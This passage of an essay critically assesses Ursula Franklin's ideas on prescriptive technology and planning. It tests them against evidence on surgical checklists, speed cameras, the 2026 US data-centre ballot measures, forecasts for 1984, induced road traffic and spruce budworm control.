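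Keightley traces those habits mainly to ancestor worship. Shang kings made offerings to their dead fathers and grandfathers on an increasingly precise schedule, and the dead gained authority and lost personality as the generations passed. He supposes that this encouraged "protobureaucratic" ideas, which more secular governments later took over. Care for the dead is also much older than the foundries. In the fifth millennium BC, people in northern China were already cleaning the bones of their dead and reburying as many as seventy or eighty skeletons in one pit, which took much organised labour.

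Keightley sees a likeness between casting and Chinese values. A piece mould reproduces the model almost exactly, much as Chinese heroes and ancestors served as models for the living to copy, whereas a Greek smith hammered out each sword separately. But he calls this an analogy, and he prefers to think of many factors developing together rather than a few prime movers.

There are other reasons to doubt that casting had much influence on government. Most people in Shang China farmed, so only a small minority can have worked in foundries. Far more people may have learned obedience by digging. Keightley estimates that excavating and refilling the pit of one royal tomb would have occupied a hundred men for well over two hundred days. Such labour needs command but hardly any division into skilled steps. The civil service examinations came some sixteen centuries after the dynasty fell. Rome, whose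 potteries Franklin also counts as prescriptive, governed its empire with comparatively few officials.

Franklin says only that prescriptive work was one formative factor, which Keightley's approach does not rule out. But its effect is hard to separate from those of kinship, religion and forced labour. Its effect on later industry is easier to trace. The Times Higher Education article calls large workshops with a minute division of labour "perhaps the major legacy" of the Chinese Bronze Age, and follows them into iron casting, ceramics and perhaps printing.

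### The production model and what it leaves out

According to Franklin, prescriptive work reflects a way of thinking that she calls the production model. People who think this way assume that they make things under conditions they could, in principle, control completely. When control fails, they expect better knowledge, design or organisation to restore it. She contrasts this with the growth model, in which "growth occurs; it is not made." A living thing develops at its own rate, and people can only find out which conditions suit it and try to provide them.

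The growth and production models treat size differently. A growing organism has a size that suits it, and being bigger is not a merit in itself. Giants in fairy tales, for example, are often stupid. In a factory, a larger scale can lower the owner's costs, so size came to be valued for its own sake. Franklin remarks that people began to say bigger is better without ever saying for whom.

Franklin also uses the production model to explain why plans omit context. A model of a production line has no links to the place around it, so an owner can use the same one in many places. But the line still affects each place. The design does not cover pollution or the physical and mental health of the workers, so the people in charge treat these as somebody else's business. Economists call such effects externalities. Franklin says that the deterioration of the world's environment arose from this kind of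 modelling, because a process can be cheap in the marketplace and wasteful in its wider setting.

On this account, a planner can leave out context without being careless or stupid. A business may change its production line when customers complain, because it depends on them, but it doesn't depend on a neighbour who complains about the smoke. Franklin saw something similar at universities, which might respond to complaints from business leaders by adding courses in ethics for engineers or spelling for chemists. Students still moved through on a strict schedule, although every teacher knows that people learn at different rates.

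Franklin's account is too pessimistic about what production models can include. Economists have long used the idea of an externality to argue that producers should pay for the damage they do, so it is also a tool for correcting what the models leave out. Franklin's own committee on the conserver society discussed the related idea of total costing. A charge for damage covers only harm that somebody has noticed and measured, but that can still be a lot.

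Franklin is probably too hopeful about the growth model as well, because attention to a growing thing does not guarantee attention to everything around it. A farmer may give a field of wheat exactly the conditions it needs while the fertiliser runs off into the neighbour's stream.

Franklin doesn't always recognise the production model. She complained that governments count people carefully but hardly count machines, and asked why rich countries would not discuss a one-car-per-family policy when China had limited families to one child. She mentions the world's general approval of the Chinese policy without objecting. Yet the policy treated births as an output that the state could set in advance, which is a very clear case of production thinking.

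### Caring tasks and the surgical checklist

Franklin says that any task that requires immediate adjustment or caring for people or nature is best done holistically. She thinks such work is not suited to the planning and control that prescriptive tasks require.

Surgery is a good test, since the patient is wholly in the team's care and the surgeon has to respond to whatever happens during the operation. In the late 2000s the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm aloud who the patient is and which operation they are doing, check whether the patient needs antibiotics, and count the instruments at the end.

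Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. This is a very large effect for a list that takes a few minutes. By the time of the review *Surgical checklists*, the evaluations were "overwhelmingly positive".

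Ontario then made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used records of more than 200,000 operations to compare the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and chance could explain both differences. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, but not with a fall by half.

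Part of the explanation is that Ontario's patients were safer to begin with. In the four richer cities of the 2009 study, the death rate fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The 2009 study had no comparison group either, and its staff knew that researchers were watching. But the way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. Ontario's hospitals reported using it nearly every time, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote in an editorial published with the Ontario study that it had most likely failed because staff had not really used it. If he was right, they had complied only on paper, much as Franklin would have expected with a rule imposed on caring work.

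Results elsewhere are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) reviews 25 studies and finds that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. In one American study of 6,935 patients, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but deaths did not fall, and infections after other kinds of surgery showed no reliable fall. Because the study compared so many outcomes, the one striking improvement may well be due to chance. Lacassie, Ferdinand and colleagues (2016), in *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, examined 70,639 surgical cases at a Chilean teaching hospital and found almost 30 per cent lower odds of death after the checklist was introduced.

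The best evidence for the surgical checklist may come from Scotland. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), a study of all admissions to the country's acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014 linked the checklist to a 36.6 per cent relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement over the same years, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so the fall cannot be attributed to the checklist alone.

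These studies count against Franklin's claim in its broad form. At least some hospitals probably saved lives by adding a prescriptive routine to caring work. But modern surgery was never holistic in her sense. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses already specialise by process, and things go wrong when one of them assumes that another has checked something. The checklist repairs this weakness, which the division of labour created, by making them talk to each other at set moments. It still leaves the surgeon free to decide how to operate.

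Childbirth allows a more direct test, because some maternity services have the same midwife or small team care for a woman from pregnancy until after the birth, while others pass her from one specialist to the next. Sandall and colleagues pooled the randomised trials in a series of Cochrane reviews, *Midwife-led continuity models versus other models of care for childbearing women*, and found that women with continuous care were somewhat less likely to have a birth involving instruments and tended to be happier with their care. Franklin's claim therefore seems sound where the work depends on knowing a particular person, but it is much weaker for checks that are the same for everyone, such as counting the instruments.

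### Was there a golden age?

In 1990, members of Willard McCarty's e-mail list complained that Franklin was retelling the story of a fall from goodness. McCarty partly agreed, seeing in her argument a decline from a golden age of holistic work to an iron age of prescriptive work. But he thought the technologists' opposite story, in which human cleverness lifts people out of savagery, was just as false, and he warned the list not to let the story of the fall obscure the truth in Franklin's argument.

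Franklin dates the start of prescriptive casting in China to well before 1200 BC and describes Roman mass production a thousand years later. By her dates, holistic and prescriptive work existed side by side for most of recorded history, which rules out a golden age. The early period was also violent. The Shang kings whose bronzes she admired were buried with human victims, and Keightley estimates that the royal cemetery at Anyang may contain about five thousand of them.

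She also gives prescriptive work a good deal of credit. In the first lecture she says it has "raised living standards and increased well-being", and in the third she calls it exceedingly effective. McCarty's first post about the book had already noted that she attributes to prescriptive technology both the benefits people hear about daily and drawbacks they seldom think about clearly. She argues that its methods were once very constructive but have run their course and are now, in many ways, counterproductive. Someone could dispute this judgement about the present, but it does not depend on the past having been better.

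The critics were right about Franklin's tone, however. She says that prescriptive technologies spread "like an oil slick" after the Industrial Revolution, and she illustrates craft with lines by the poet Vita Sackville-West in which the craftsmen are in full control. Her account of holistic work hardly mentions poverty or drudgery. A seamstress sewing shirts by hand in the 1840s could control every stitch and still earn next to nothing, because she did not control the price. Franklin's definition of holistic work covers the process but not the terms of sale, which may matter more to the worker.

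Franklin does not propose that everyone return to craft work. In the debates over machinery in industrial Britain, she favours Robert Owen, a mill owner who wanted profit-sharing and cooperative work but assumed that mills would remain. However, Owen also preferred the spade to the new farm machinery, so critics who think she wants such a return could cite him too.

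## Planners and the people they plan for

Franklin bases her account of planning on the fact that somebody has to arrange the steps of prescriptive work in advance. She leaves aside the grand designs of palaces and capital cities such as Washington. She prefers a dictionary definition of planning, "arranging beforehand", because it implies plannees as well as planners. She remarks that planning is much more fun than living under somebody else's plan.

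Franklin traces modern planning partly to the discipline that Michel Foucault described in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). French army regulations of 1743 divided the handling of a weapon into separate movements, with thirteen for raising it to the shoulder. Schools timed their pupils to the minute. Franklin says factory owners often planned their buildings less to raise output than to guard against workers doing something unexpected.

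Unlike a drill, many plans suit the people who follow them. Passengers gladly conform to a bus timetable, for example, because they need it to catch the bus. Franklin worries about planning done without the knowledge or consent of the people being planned for, the "plannees". She adds that the experts who do it tend to have studied together, belong to the same social class and move easily between government and industry, and that they rarely have to live with the results. She therefore thinks that how effectively plannees take part in long-term planning is "a true measure of democracy" in a technological society.

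### Avoidance and counter-planning

When Franklin blames a plan's failure on neglect of the plannees, she means neglect of their reactions, counter-planning and avoidance strategies. She does not define these terms, but people who counter-plan try to replace the plan with another arrangement, while people who avoid it leave it in place and work around it. Avoidance is harder to see because people who do it have good reason to keep quiet, so the planner may go on believing that the plan works.

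Franklin says avoidance would be well worth studying but cites nobody who had studied it. The political scientist James Scott had done so in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), which describes a Malaysian rice village where poor people seldom confronted the richer farmers but dragged their feet, pilfered and feigned ignorance. When the farmers started hiring combine harvesters, groups of women tried to boycott those farmers by refusing to transplant their rice, but the boycott collapsed and the farmers kept using the machines.

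Scott's village poses a problem for Franklin's explanation. If people resist successful plans as well as failed ones, finding some resistance to a failed plan does not show that it caused the failure. One would have to show that the resistance was strong enough to affect the outcome.

### Speed limits

Franklin's main example is the speed limit, which governments introduced for safety. By her account, police used to enforce it by driving clearly marked cars at the limit, and the traffic around them did the same. Radar traps changed the aim from a safe flow of traffic to the deterrence of individuals, who would slow down for fear of a fine. Drivers then bought "fuzz-busters", which detect police radar. The police acquired a device that detects fuzz-busters, and in 1989 Franklin expected another that would warn drivers about the police's new detector.

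A radar gun needs a readable echo from the car, so its microwave signal has to travel there and back. The signal has to travel only one way to reach a radar detector in the car, so the detector can pick it up from much further away, which gives the driver an advantage at first. But a typical detector contains a small oscillator that leaks a faint signal of its own, which police receivers could find. Manufacturers responded with better shielding, and with detectors that shut down when they picked up the leak from the police receiver.

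Franklin concludes that a shared problem of road safety had become a private problem of fines and demerit points. She suspects that the devices for catching people also kept anyone from developing ways to make traffic as a whole safer. She thinks tools generally have this effect. Once a laboratory owns an electron microscope, it is hard to persuade students to use an optical one. She advises a community offered a technical solution to consider what it may prevent as well as its promised benefits.

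Some evidence supports Franklin. For *The Duration of Speed Reductions Attributable to Radar Detectors*, Teed, Lund and Knoblauch (1993) switched on police radar beside American highways and found that many of the fastest drivers slowed down immediately, but that most of the effect had disappeared a mile further on.

The marked patrol car had the same weakness, however. Hauer, Ahlin and Bowser (1982), in *Speed Enforcement and Speed Choice*, found that the effect of visible police on drivers' speed halved roughly every 900 metres beyond them. Those drivers were presumably afraid of a ticket too. The main difference is that drivers can spot a marked car without a device.

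Automated enforcement also seems to make roads safer, whatever it does to drivers' attitudes. Drivers who brake for a camera make the plan less effective, but they don't defeat it. The Cochrane review *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson and colleagues, 2010) examined 35 studies, and those that counted crashes near the cameras reported falls of 8 to 49 per cent. Few of the studies were of high quality, but nearly all pointed the same way.

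Engineers have since addressed the braking with cameras that time each car between two points, which may be miles apart, so a driver gains nothing by slowing down only at either end. Owen, Ursachi and Allsop (2016), writing for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, estimated that such cameras reduced fatal and serious collisions by about 36 per cent. The engineers had studied how plannees respond and designed for it, which is half of what Franklin asks, but they could do this without involving drivers in the planning.

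Toronto, Franklin's own city, put speed cameras near schools. Researchers at the city's Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University reported in 2025 that the cameras had cut the share of vehicles speeding by 45 per cent. Vandals repeatedly cut down the camera on Parkside Drive, and once left it in a pond. In November 2025 the provincial government, whose premier had called the cameras a cash grab, banned them throughout Ontario.

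The children walking to those schools were plannees too, and the cameras worked for them, even if one could count this as a plan that failed because the planners ignored the plannees. A driver with a radar detector protects their licence by putting other people at risk. Franklin admires the ingenuity with which people sabotage the plans imposed on them, but does not ask who is harmed. A planner can learn from widespread avoidance that the plan goes against what many people want, but not whether those people should get what they want.

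### What plans prevent

Writing about weapons, Franklin also argues that at some point planning turns into prophecy "by what the plans and structures prevent". A new weapons system may take ten years or more from design to deployment, and during that time the state has to guarantee both the money and an enemy credible enough to justify spending it. The forecast that the country will need arms then comes true in a sense, because the money and the engineers have gone into arms and nobody has built the alternatives, such as civilian defence.

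Claims about things that never happened are hard to test. Franklin offers Japan as a comparison, saying that peace treaties kept it from rebuilding its armed forces and that it became a high-tech success because of this. In fact, the restriction came from its 1947 constitution, and Japan has had substantial Self-Defense Forces since 1954, though it spent relatively little on them. She also predicted that the arms industry would quickly find new enemies once the Soviet Union no longer served as one. But American military spending fell by about a third in real terms between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, so the structures that sustained it weakened more than she expected.

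A better example from Franklin's lectures is Ontario Hydro, the province's public electricity company, which for decades supplied power at 25 cycles a second while the rest of the continent had adopted 60. She wonders whether it did so partly to keep competitors out. Anyone who bought a motor in Ontario had to buy one that suited the local supply, which strengthened the case for keeping that supply. The company eventually converted, in an operation she calls organised and efficient, so a plan that shuts out alternatives for a long time may not do so permanently.

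Franklin saw a conflict in Toronto between the city as a habitat for residents and the city as a resource base for business. She thinks democratic planning could balance the two, but that in practice the balance usually tips against the habitat. She says Sunday shopping is fine for the resource users but not so good for the community.

Her side lost when Ontario legalised Sunday shopping in 1992. But most households include people from both groups. A nurse who works all week may be glad that shops open on Sunday, while her son, who works at the till, would rather be at home. Each of them is both a resident and part of the resource, and asking the plannees would have produced disagreement as well as an answer.

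### Building first and debating later

Franklin argues that since the Industrial Revolution, industry has depended on governments to supply roads, harbours, power lines and trained workers, and that people have come to regard this as a normal public duty. She distinguishes divisible benefits from indivisible ones. Tomatoes grown by a group of friends are a divisible benefit, because the friends can share the crop among themselves and exclude anyone who did not help. If the same friends make the battery-recycling plant down the street clean up, the cleaner air is an indivisible benefit, because even neighbours who did nothing breathe it. In her view, taxes exist to pay for indivisible benefits, but governments have increasingly spent them on infrastructure that produces divisible benefits for private firms.

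The public seldom gets to debate this infrastructure before it is built. Franklin says that most political systems have no place for such a debate when somebody is planning a technology on a national scale, as with Canada's nuclear reactors. People see what a project means only after it exists.

Ontario Hydro is a partial exception, though Franklin does not say so. Its founder, Adam Beck, promised cheap electricity for all citizens, but she thinks the real purpose was to attract industry. Still, voters in Toronto and several smaller towns were consulted, and in January 1907 they approved by-laws in favour of buying its power, though they may not have foreseen the chemical plants at Niagara Falls. Electricity also lit their houses, so its benefits were harder to sort into two kinds than tomatoes and clean air.

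### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Data centres are large buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence and most online services. They use a great deal of electricity, and nearby residents also complain of noise, water use and pollution. On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them.

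The measures varied in force. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that some Ohio towns banned data centres outright, others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts, and several places in Illinois voted on non-binding advisory questions. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. In a plain example of counter-planning, citizens' petitions rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures, as Mahoney (2026) found in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

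Mahoney also writes that voters everywhere but Harwood either banned data centres or halted all the planned ones. This is too strong. Trenton, Ohio, for example, changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres in an industrial district. From September it approved plans by the developer Prologis for a building of nearly a million square feet that would draw 250 megawatts, and in December it issued a zoning certificate. A resident appealed against the site plan in April 2026. The city kept issuing permits during the appeal, according to Prologis, and the appeal failed in June.

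Residents then tried to put a ban on the ballot. DeLancey (2026) reported in *'They are afraid'* that the city rejected their petition and they sued. The measure still reached the ballot, and about 80 per cent of voters approved a limit of 25 megawatts, a tenth of what the project needs. Nine days later Prologis sued in federal court. It argues that Ohio's vested rights principle protects a developer who holds valid permits and has spent heavily in reliance on them, and says it has already spent more than $42 million. Knobel (2026) reported in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* that construction was still going on in mid-November.

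The city is officially defending the voters' decision, but the residents do not trust it to do so. These plannees won the vote by four to one, yet they had to ask a court to let them join the case. Their lawyers argued that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal", as Nissley (2026) reports in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*.

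In November, the planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data centre by five votes to nil. The city had tightened its rules the month before, but the old rules still covered the project because the developer had applied under them. Votes for tighter rules can stop later projects and show developers what to expect elsewhere. They may also affect a protected project a little, since the builders in Bethlehem said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as they could. But a vote cannot easily take back a permit, and in some towns residents do not get a vote. In September, the Ohio Supreme Court blocked a ballot measure on data centres in Wilmington (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

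Opposition is much easier before anybody has a permit. *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026) reports that officials in a township south of Lansing told developers to "cease all efforts" within days of hearing the idea. No court had to decide what the developers were owed. This case fits Franklin's point about timing very well. Trenton has so far been a weaker example of her explanation of failed plans, because Prologis may still get its building.

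### Consent and who turns up

One could reply to Franklin that plannees in a democracy have already consented, because they elected the government that made the plan. Somebody has to decide where substations and sewage works go, and if each town held its own vote, there might be nowhere to put them. Most people who use a data centre live elsewhere and had no vote in Trenton.

Such questions can also come up directly in elections. Many winning candidates in November had promised to clamp down on data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas the new senator, James Talarico, had called for ending a sales-tax exemption for them that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, as Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Franklin thought nobody debated this sort of public support for private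 industry.

But the tax break and many of the buildings came first. Electing a council also gives only weak consent to any one of its decisions, because voters choose a whole list of policies at once and cannot reject just one. Trenton's government allowed the data centre, and four in five voters then backed a limit that would have kept it out, so it is hard to argue that they had consented all along.

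Participation can also be a sham. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government's Model Cities programme, described this in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She called the middle rungs of informing, consultation and placation "tokenism" because people can speak there but cannot make anyone act on what they say. The Trenton resident's appeal belongs at about this level. Franklin partly guards against this objection by asking how effective participation is rather than how much of it there is, though she does not say how to measure its effectiveness.

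A harder objection is that participation can work and still serve the wrong people. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 towns and cities around Boston. The people who spoke were older than other voters and more likely to be men, homeowners and long-standing residents, and they overwhelmingly opposed new housing. Yet in 2010 Massachusetts voters had chosen to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. People who might have moved into the new homes were also plannees, but they did not live there yet and could hardly attend the meetings.

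A ballot reaches many more people than a meeting, so it is harder for a few loud people to dominate. But meetings tend to happen early, while a plan is still easy to change and few people have heard of it, whereas ballots tend to come once enough people are angry, which is often after the permits are issued. One of the November measures is meant to bring the vote forward. According to Trapnell, a Wisconsin community will now require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. That should give everyone a say before the developer has much to defend in court, although they will still only be able to accept or refuse a plan someone else drew up.

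## Why forecasts underrate the responses of people and nature

Every plan contains a forecast. A company that buys land for a data centre expects the town's rules to stay as they are, and the promoters of the sewing machine expected families to go on sewing at home. In her fourth lecture, Franklin says she thinks that expectations like these fail for a recurring reason. She adds that one would expect to learn much from careful predictions that turn out "totally out of whack", but few people had studied them, perhaps because going back over them is uncomfortable.

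Her argument comes down to five statements.

1. Planners usually assume that the surroundings of a plan will stay stable and that any responses will be predictable.
2. Those surroundings, which she calls context, consist of people and nature.
3. People and nature respond to what planners do.
4. Each response changes the situation, so planners take their next step in circumstances they did not plan for.
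5. Forecasts that leave out these responses therefore go wrong.

Franklin points out that industries, offices and schools transfer planning procedures from one use to another without regard to context. This practice makes sense only if people in each new place behave much like those in the last.

It is easier to accept that people respond than that nature does. Franklin partly blames the word "environment", which means whatever surrounds *us* and so makes nature sound like one more piece of infrastructure. She wishes the Canadian government would treat nature as it has always treated the United States, as a great power that may retaliate, and ask "What will nature do?" before asking what the Americans will do. Nature does not choose its responses as a government does, but her advice to find out what they will be before acting is sound.

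A forecast that ignores the responses of people and nature can still be right, because those responses may be too small to matter or may cancel each other out. The conclusion therefore follows only if the missing responses are large and mostly push in one direction, which depends on the case.

### Current and counter-current

Franklin compares context to electrical induction, in which two circuits affect each other through what engineers call inductive coupling. When the current in one coil of wire changes, its magnetic field changes too, and this produces a voltage in a coil beside it. The voltage equals the rate at which the current changes multiplied by the mutual inductance, which depends on the size of the coils, how many turns they have and how far apart they are. If the second coil forms a closed circuit, a current flows in it. The magnetic field of this current opposes the change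 that produced it and so alters the conditions in the first coil.

A strong magnet dropped down a copper pipe shows the effect. Copper is not magnetic, but the falling magnet induces currents in the pipe wall, and their field slows the magnet so much that it drifts down.

Much of this also applies to plans. A steady current induces nothing, and people used to a bus timetable likewise react only when it changes. The strength of the reaction also depends on how closely the two sides are linked. A changing current induces only another current, but Franklin adds that change produces further changes "often in different dimensions and magnitudes". For example, when police bought radar to slow traffic, a trade in electronic gadgets developed in response.

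The comparison fails in two respects. An induced current always opposes the change that causes it, whereas people sometimes reinforce a change. When parents hear that a school is improving, for example, ambitious families may move nearby and improve it further. Engineers can also calculate the mutual inductance before they switch anything on, as they do when designing transformers, and so predict the counter-current. If plans go wrong, it must be because planners have not measured the equivalent coupling, or because in human affairs the coupling changes from one occasion to the next.

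### What the experts expected of 1984

Franklin takes her evidence from *The World in 1984*, a collection of forecasts. In 1964 the British magazine New Scientist, edited by Nigel Calder, asked scientists from many countries what their field or country would be like twenty years later. Franklin chose the collection because the contributors knew their subjects and did not have to look very far ahead.

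A senior IBM official forecast that by 1984 offices would communicate only by computer and use no paper. Few office workers had a computer on their desk in 1984, and most of those computers were not connected to each other. The forecast failed at first because computers spread more slowly than he expected, and people's responses to them mattered only later. Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper reported in *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2002) that organisations used about 40 per cent more paper on average after they introduced e-mail, because people printed out what they wanted to read. Office workers in rich countries began to use less paper only after about 2000. Franklin's explanation, that forecasts underrate people's responses, therefore fits the 1990s better than 1984.

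A vice-president of Canada's National Research Council expected the country to have at least 35 million people by 1984. That required growth of 3 per cent a year from about 19 million in 1964, a little faster than during the baby boom of the 1950s. The population was under 26 million in 1984 and did not reach 35 million until about 2013. In this case, people's behaviour did cause the error. Canadian women were having nearly four children each around 1960 and fewer than two by the mid-1970s. The contraceptive pill was already on sale when he wrote, though Canadian law did not let doctors prescribe it for contraception until 1969.

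The same man thought that the number of cars per person would level off before 1984, because the roads and car parks would be so full that another car would be useless. Canada had roughly one motor vehicle for every three people in 1964 and more than one for every two by 1984. Franklin thinks he went wrong because he overlooked politics. She says that of course governments would build the roads, even over the best farmland, and would favour garages over housing for the poor.

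Franklin is right about the roads, but this forecaster did consider how people would respond. He expected crowding to keep drivers from buying cars, and he based his forecast on that. His mistake was to leave out what governments would do about the crowding. This case is awkward for her argument as it stands, since a forecaster can think about responses and still pick the wrong one.

He also thought that Canadians might dial the public library in 1984 and read any book on the television screen, while "the blind, the lazy and the illiterate" listened instead. This came true about twenty years late. Many public libraries now lend e-books and audiobooks to people at home, though not "any book", because publishers decide which titles libraries may lend and on what terms. In 2019 the publisher Macmillan restricted libraries to a single copy of each new e-book for its first eight weeks. A number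 of libraries boycotted Macmillan, which dropped the rule the following spring. A forecaster in 1964 could not have been expected to predict that dispute, but might have guessed that publishers would not let everyone read everything free of charge.

Franklin also objects that the contributors foresaw hunger in poor countries but never in rich ones. Canada's first food bank opened in Edmonton in 1981.

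In the Canadian essay, the author correctly expected the country to go on exporting wheat, pulp and paper, iron ore and nickel. Canada exported all of them in 1984, which Franklin reports without comment.

### New roads and new traffic

Economists have since measured the problem with the forecast about cars by studying what happens when governments build the roads. Induced traffic is driving that people would not have done without the new road. Its size is hard to establish, because planners tend to build roads where they expect traffic to grow anyway.

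Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, avoided this problem for American cities by using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, the railway routes of 1898 and the paths of early explorers. These influenced where the highways went but presumably had little to do with how much people later wanted to drive. The paper found that the distance people drive rises in proportion to the length of interstate lanes, and probably a little less than that for other kinds of road.

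Suppose a city has 1,000 lane-kilometres of interstate, on which people drive 10 million kilometres a day, so each lane carries an average of 10,000 vehicles a day. The city adds 100 lane-kilometres to relieve congestion.

- A planner who assumes that people will drive as much as before divides 10 million by 1,100 and gets about 9,090 vehicles per lane, a fall of 9 per cent.
- If driving rises in proportion, people cover 11 million kilometres, and each lane carries 10,000 vehicles as it did before.

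Suppose V = cLᵉ, where V is the distance driven, L is the length of the lanes, c is a constant and e measures how strongly drivers respond to new lanes. The traffic on each lane is then V/L = cLᵉ⁻¹. If e is zero, the planner's forecast is right. If e is one, as Duranton and Turner found for interstates, building more lanes doesn't reduce the traffic on each one. If e is one half, adding 10 per cent to the length of the lanes reduces the traffic on each by nearly 5 per cent, about half of what the planner forecast.

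The extra driving came from residents who drove more, commercial traffic and people who moved to the city. Very little of it had shifted from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that providing public transport changed how much people drove. The likely reason is the same, that when some drivers take the train, others use the space they leave.

These are averages across many cities, and a bypass in a shrinking town may well relieve congestion permanently. The new trips also have value to the people who make them, so a road that fails to shorten queues has still succeeded if its purpose was to let people travel more.

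Induced traffic supports Franklin better than any of her own examples, because forecasters left it out and it was large enough to wipe out the benefit they had promised. But it also shows how predictable people's responses can be. The economist Anthony Downs had described the pattern in 1962, two years before the forecast that Canadian roads would simply fill up. In Britain, the government's advisory committee on trunk roads concluded in 1994 that new roads could generate traffic, and official appraisal methods then began to allow for it. Planners could have corrected the error much sooner by adding a single number, so the delay seems to have had more to do with habit or enthusiasm for roads than with unpredictable drivers.

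### The spruce budworm

Franklin refers her audience to the ecologist C.S. Holling for the responses of nature, though she says she has no time to explain his work. His best-known case is the spruce budworm in Canada, a moth whose larvae eat the needles of balsam fir and spruce. Every few decades it kills much of the mature softwood forest in the areas it attacks.

In *A Case Study of Forest Ecosystem/Pest Management*, Holling, Dantzig and colleagues (1975) used tree rings to count four outbreaks since 1770. Each lasted 7 to 16 years, with 34 to 72 years between them. Between outbreaks the insect was so rare that people could barely detect it, but its numbers could then grow about ten-thousandfold in three or four years.

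1. While budworms are few, birds and parasites eat enough of them to keep their numbers low.
2. The forest meanwhile recovers from the last outbreak, and balsam fir, the budworm's favourite food, crowds out spruce and birch.
3. Several warm, dry summers in a row let the larvae develop quickly, and their numbers pass a threshold above which the birds and parasites cannot keep up.
4. An outbreak follows whatever the weather does next, and it ends where it began once the trees there have died.

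In the early 1950s foresters in New Brunswick believed that the insecticide DDT could bring the spruce budworm back to pre-outbreak numbers. In 1952 aircraft sprayed more than 186,000 hectares, killing up to 99 per cent of the larvae in some stands of trees, but the outbreak kept spreading and numbers in the sprayed areas soon recovered (Johns, Bowden and colleagues, 2019, *A Conceptual Framework for the Spruce Budworm Early Intervention Strategy*).

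Killing 99 per cent of the insects was not enough because the survivors could multiply quickly. A ten-thousandfold rise in four years is tenfold a year, so a population cut to a hundredth of its size could recover in about two years. This estimate is rough because insects that are already numerous and short of food multiply more slowly, while moths flying in from unsprayed forest would speed the recovery. According to Holling and colleagues, these moths commonly travelled about 50 miles.

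The foresters then settled for keeping the trees alive with smaller doses of insecticide, and by that standard they did well. Gray and MacKinnon report in *Historical spruce budworm defoliation records adjusted for insecticide protection in New Brunswick* that in many years of the last outbreak, spraying covered nearly half of the moderately and severely infested area and significantly reduced needle loss.

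Spraying against budworm keeps fir trees alive, but living firs are also the budworm's food. Holling and colleagues concluded that the spraying had kept the forest permanently on the edge of an outbreak, over a much larger area than before. *Forest insects, forest fires, and resilience* (Holling, 1981) describes the same pattern in the control of forest fires. Both policies worked in the short term but left forests open to more costly and extensive outbreaks than any before. The usual explanation for the fires is that putting out small ones lets fuel build up for a large one.

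People responded to the spraying as well. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* (Clark, Jones and Holling, 1979) reports that during the three years of the study, researchers published new findings about the insecticides' side effects and courts made unprecedented rulings on the sprayers' liability. Insecticide, which people had grudgingly accepted, became a political liability, and the decisions moved from civil servants to provincial and federal cabinets. The study also changed the managers' plan to reduce their timber stocks, by showing that these were already badly depleted.

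Clark and colleagues think resource managers had implicitly assumed an "infinitely forgiving Nature", which always recovers from mistakes. They warn that years of success can make an organisation too rigid to react in time when conditions change. This explains the failure better than neglect does, because the New Brunswick foresters were watching the insect closely and had thirty years of excellent data.

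*Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm Choristoneura Fumiferana*, published by T. Royama in 1984, instead proposes that budworm numbers rise and fall together across a whole region, mainly because the budworm's natural enemies multiply a few years after it does, and that invading moths act only as "fertilizers" for outbreaks that were coming anyway. If so, spraying is unlikely to have caused the outbreaks. Johns and colleagues reply that nobody had detailed data on the early stage of an outbreak when Royama wrote. They think recent studies favour an updated version of the older threshold idea.

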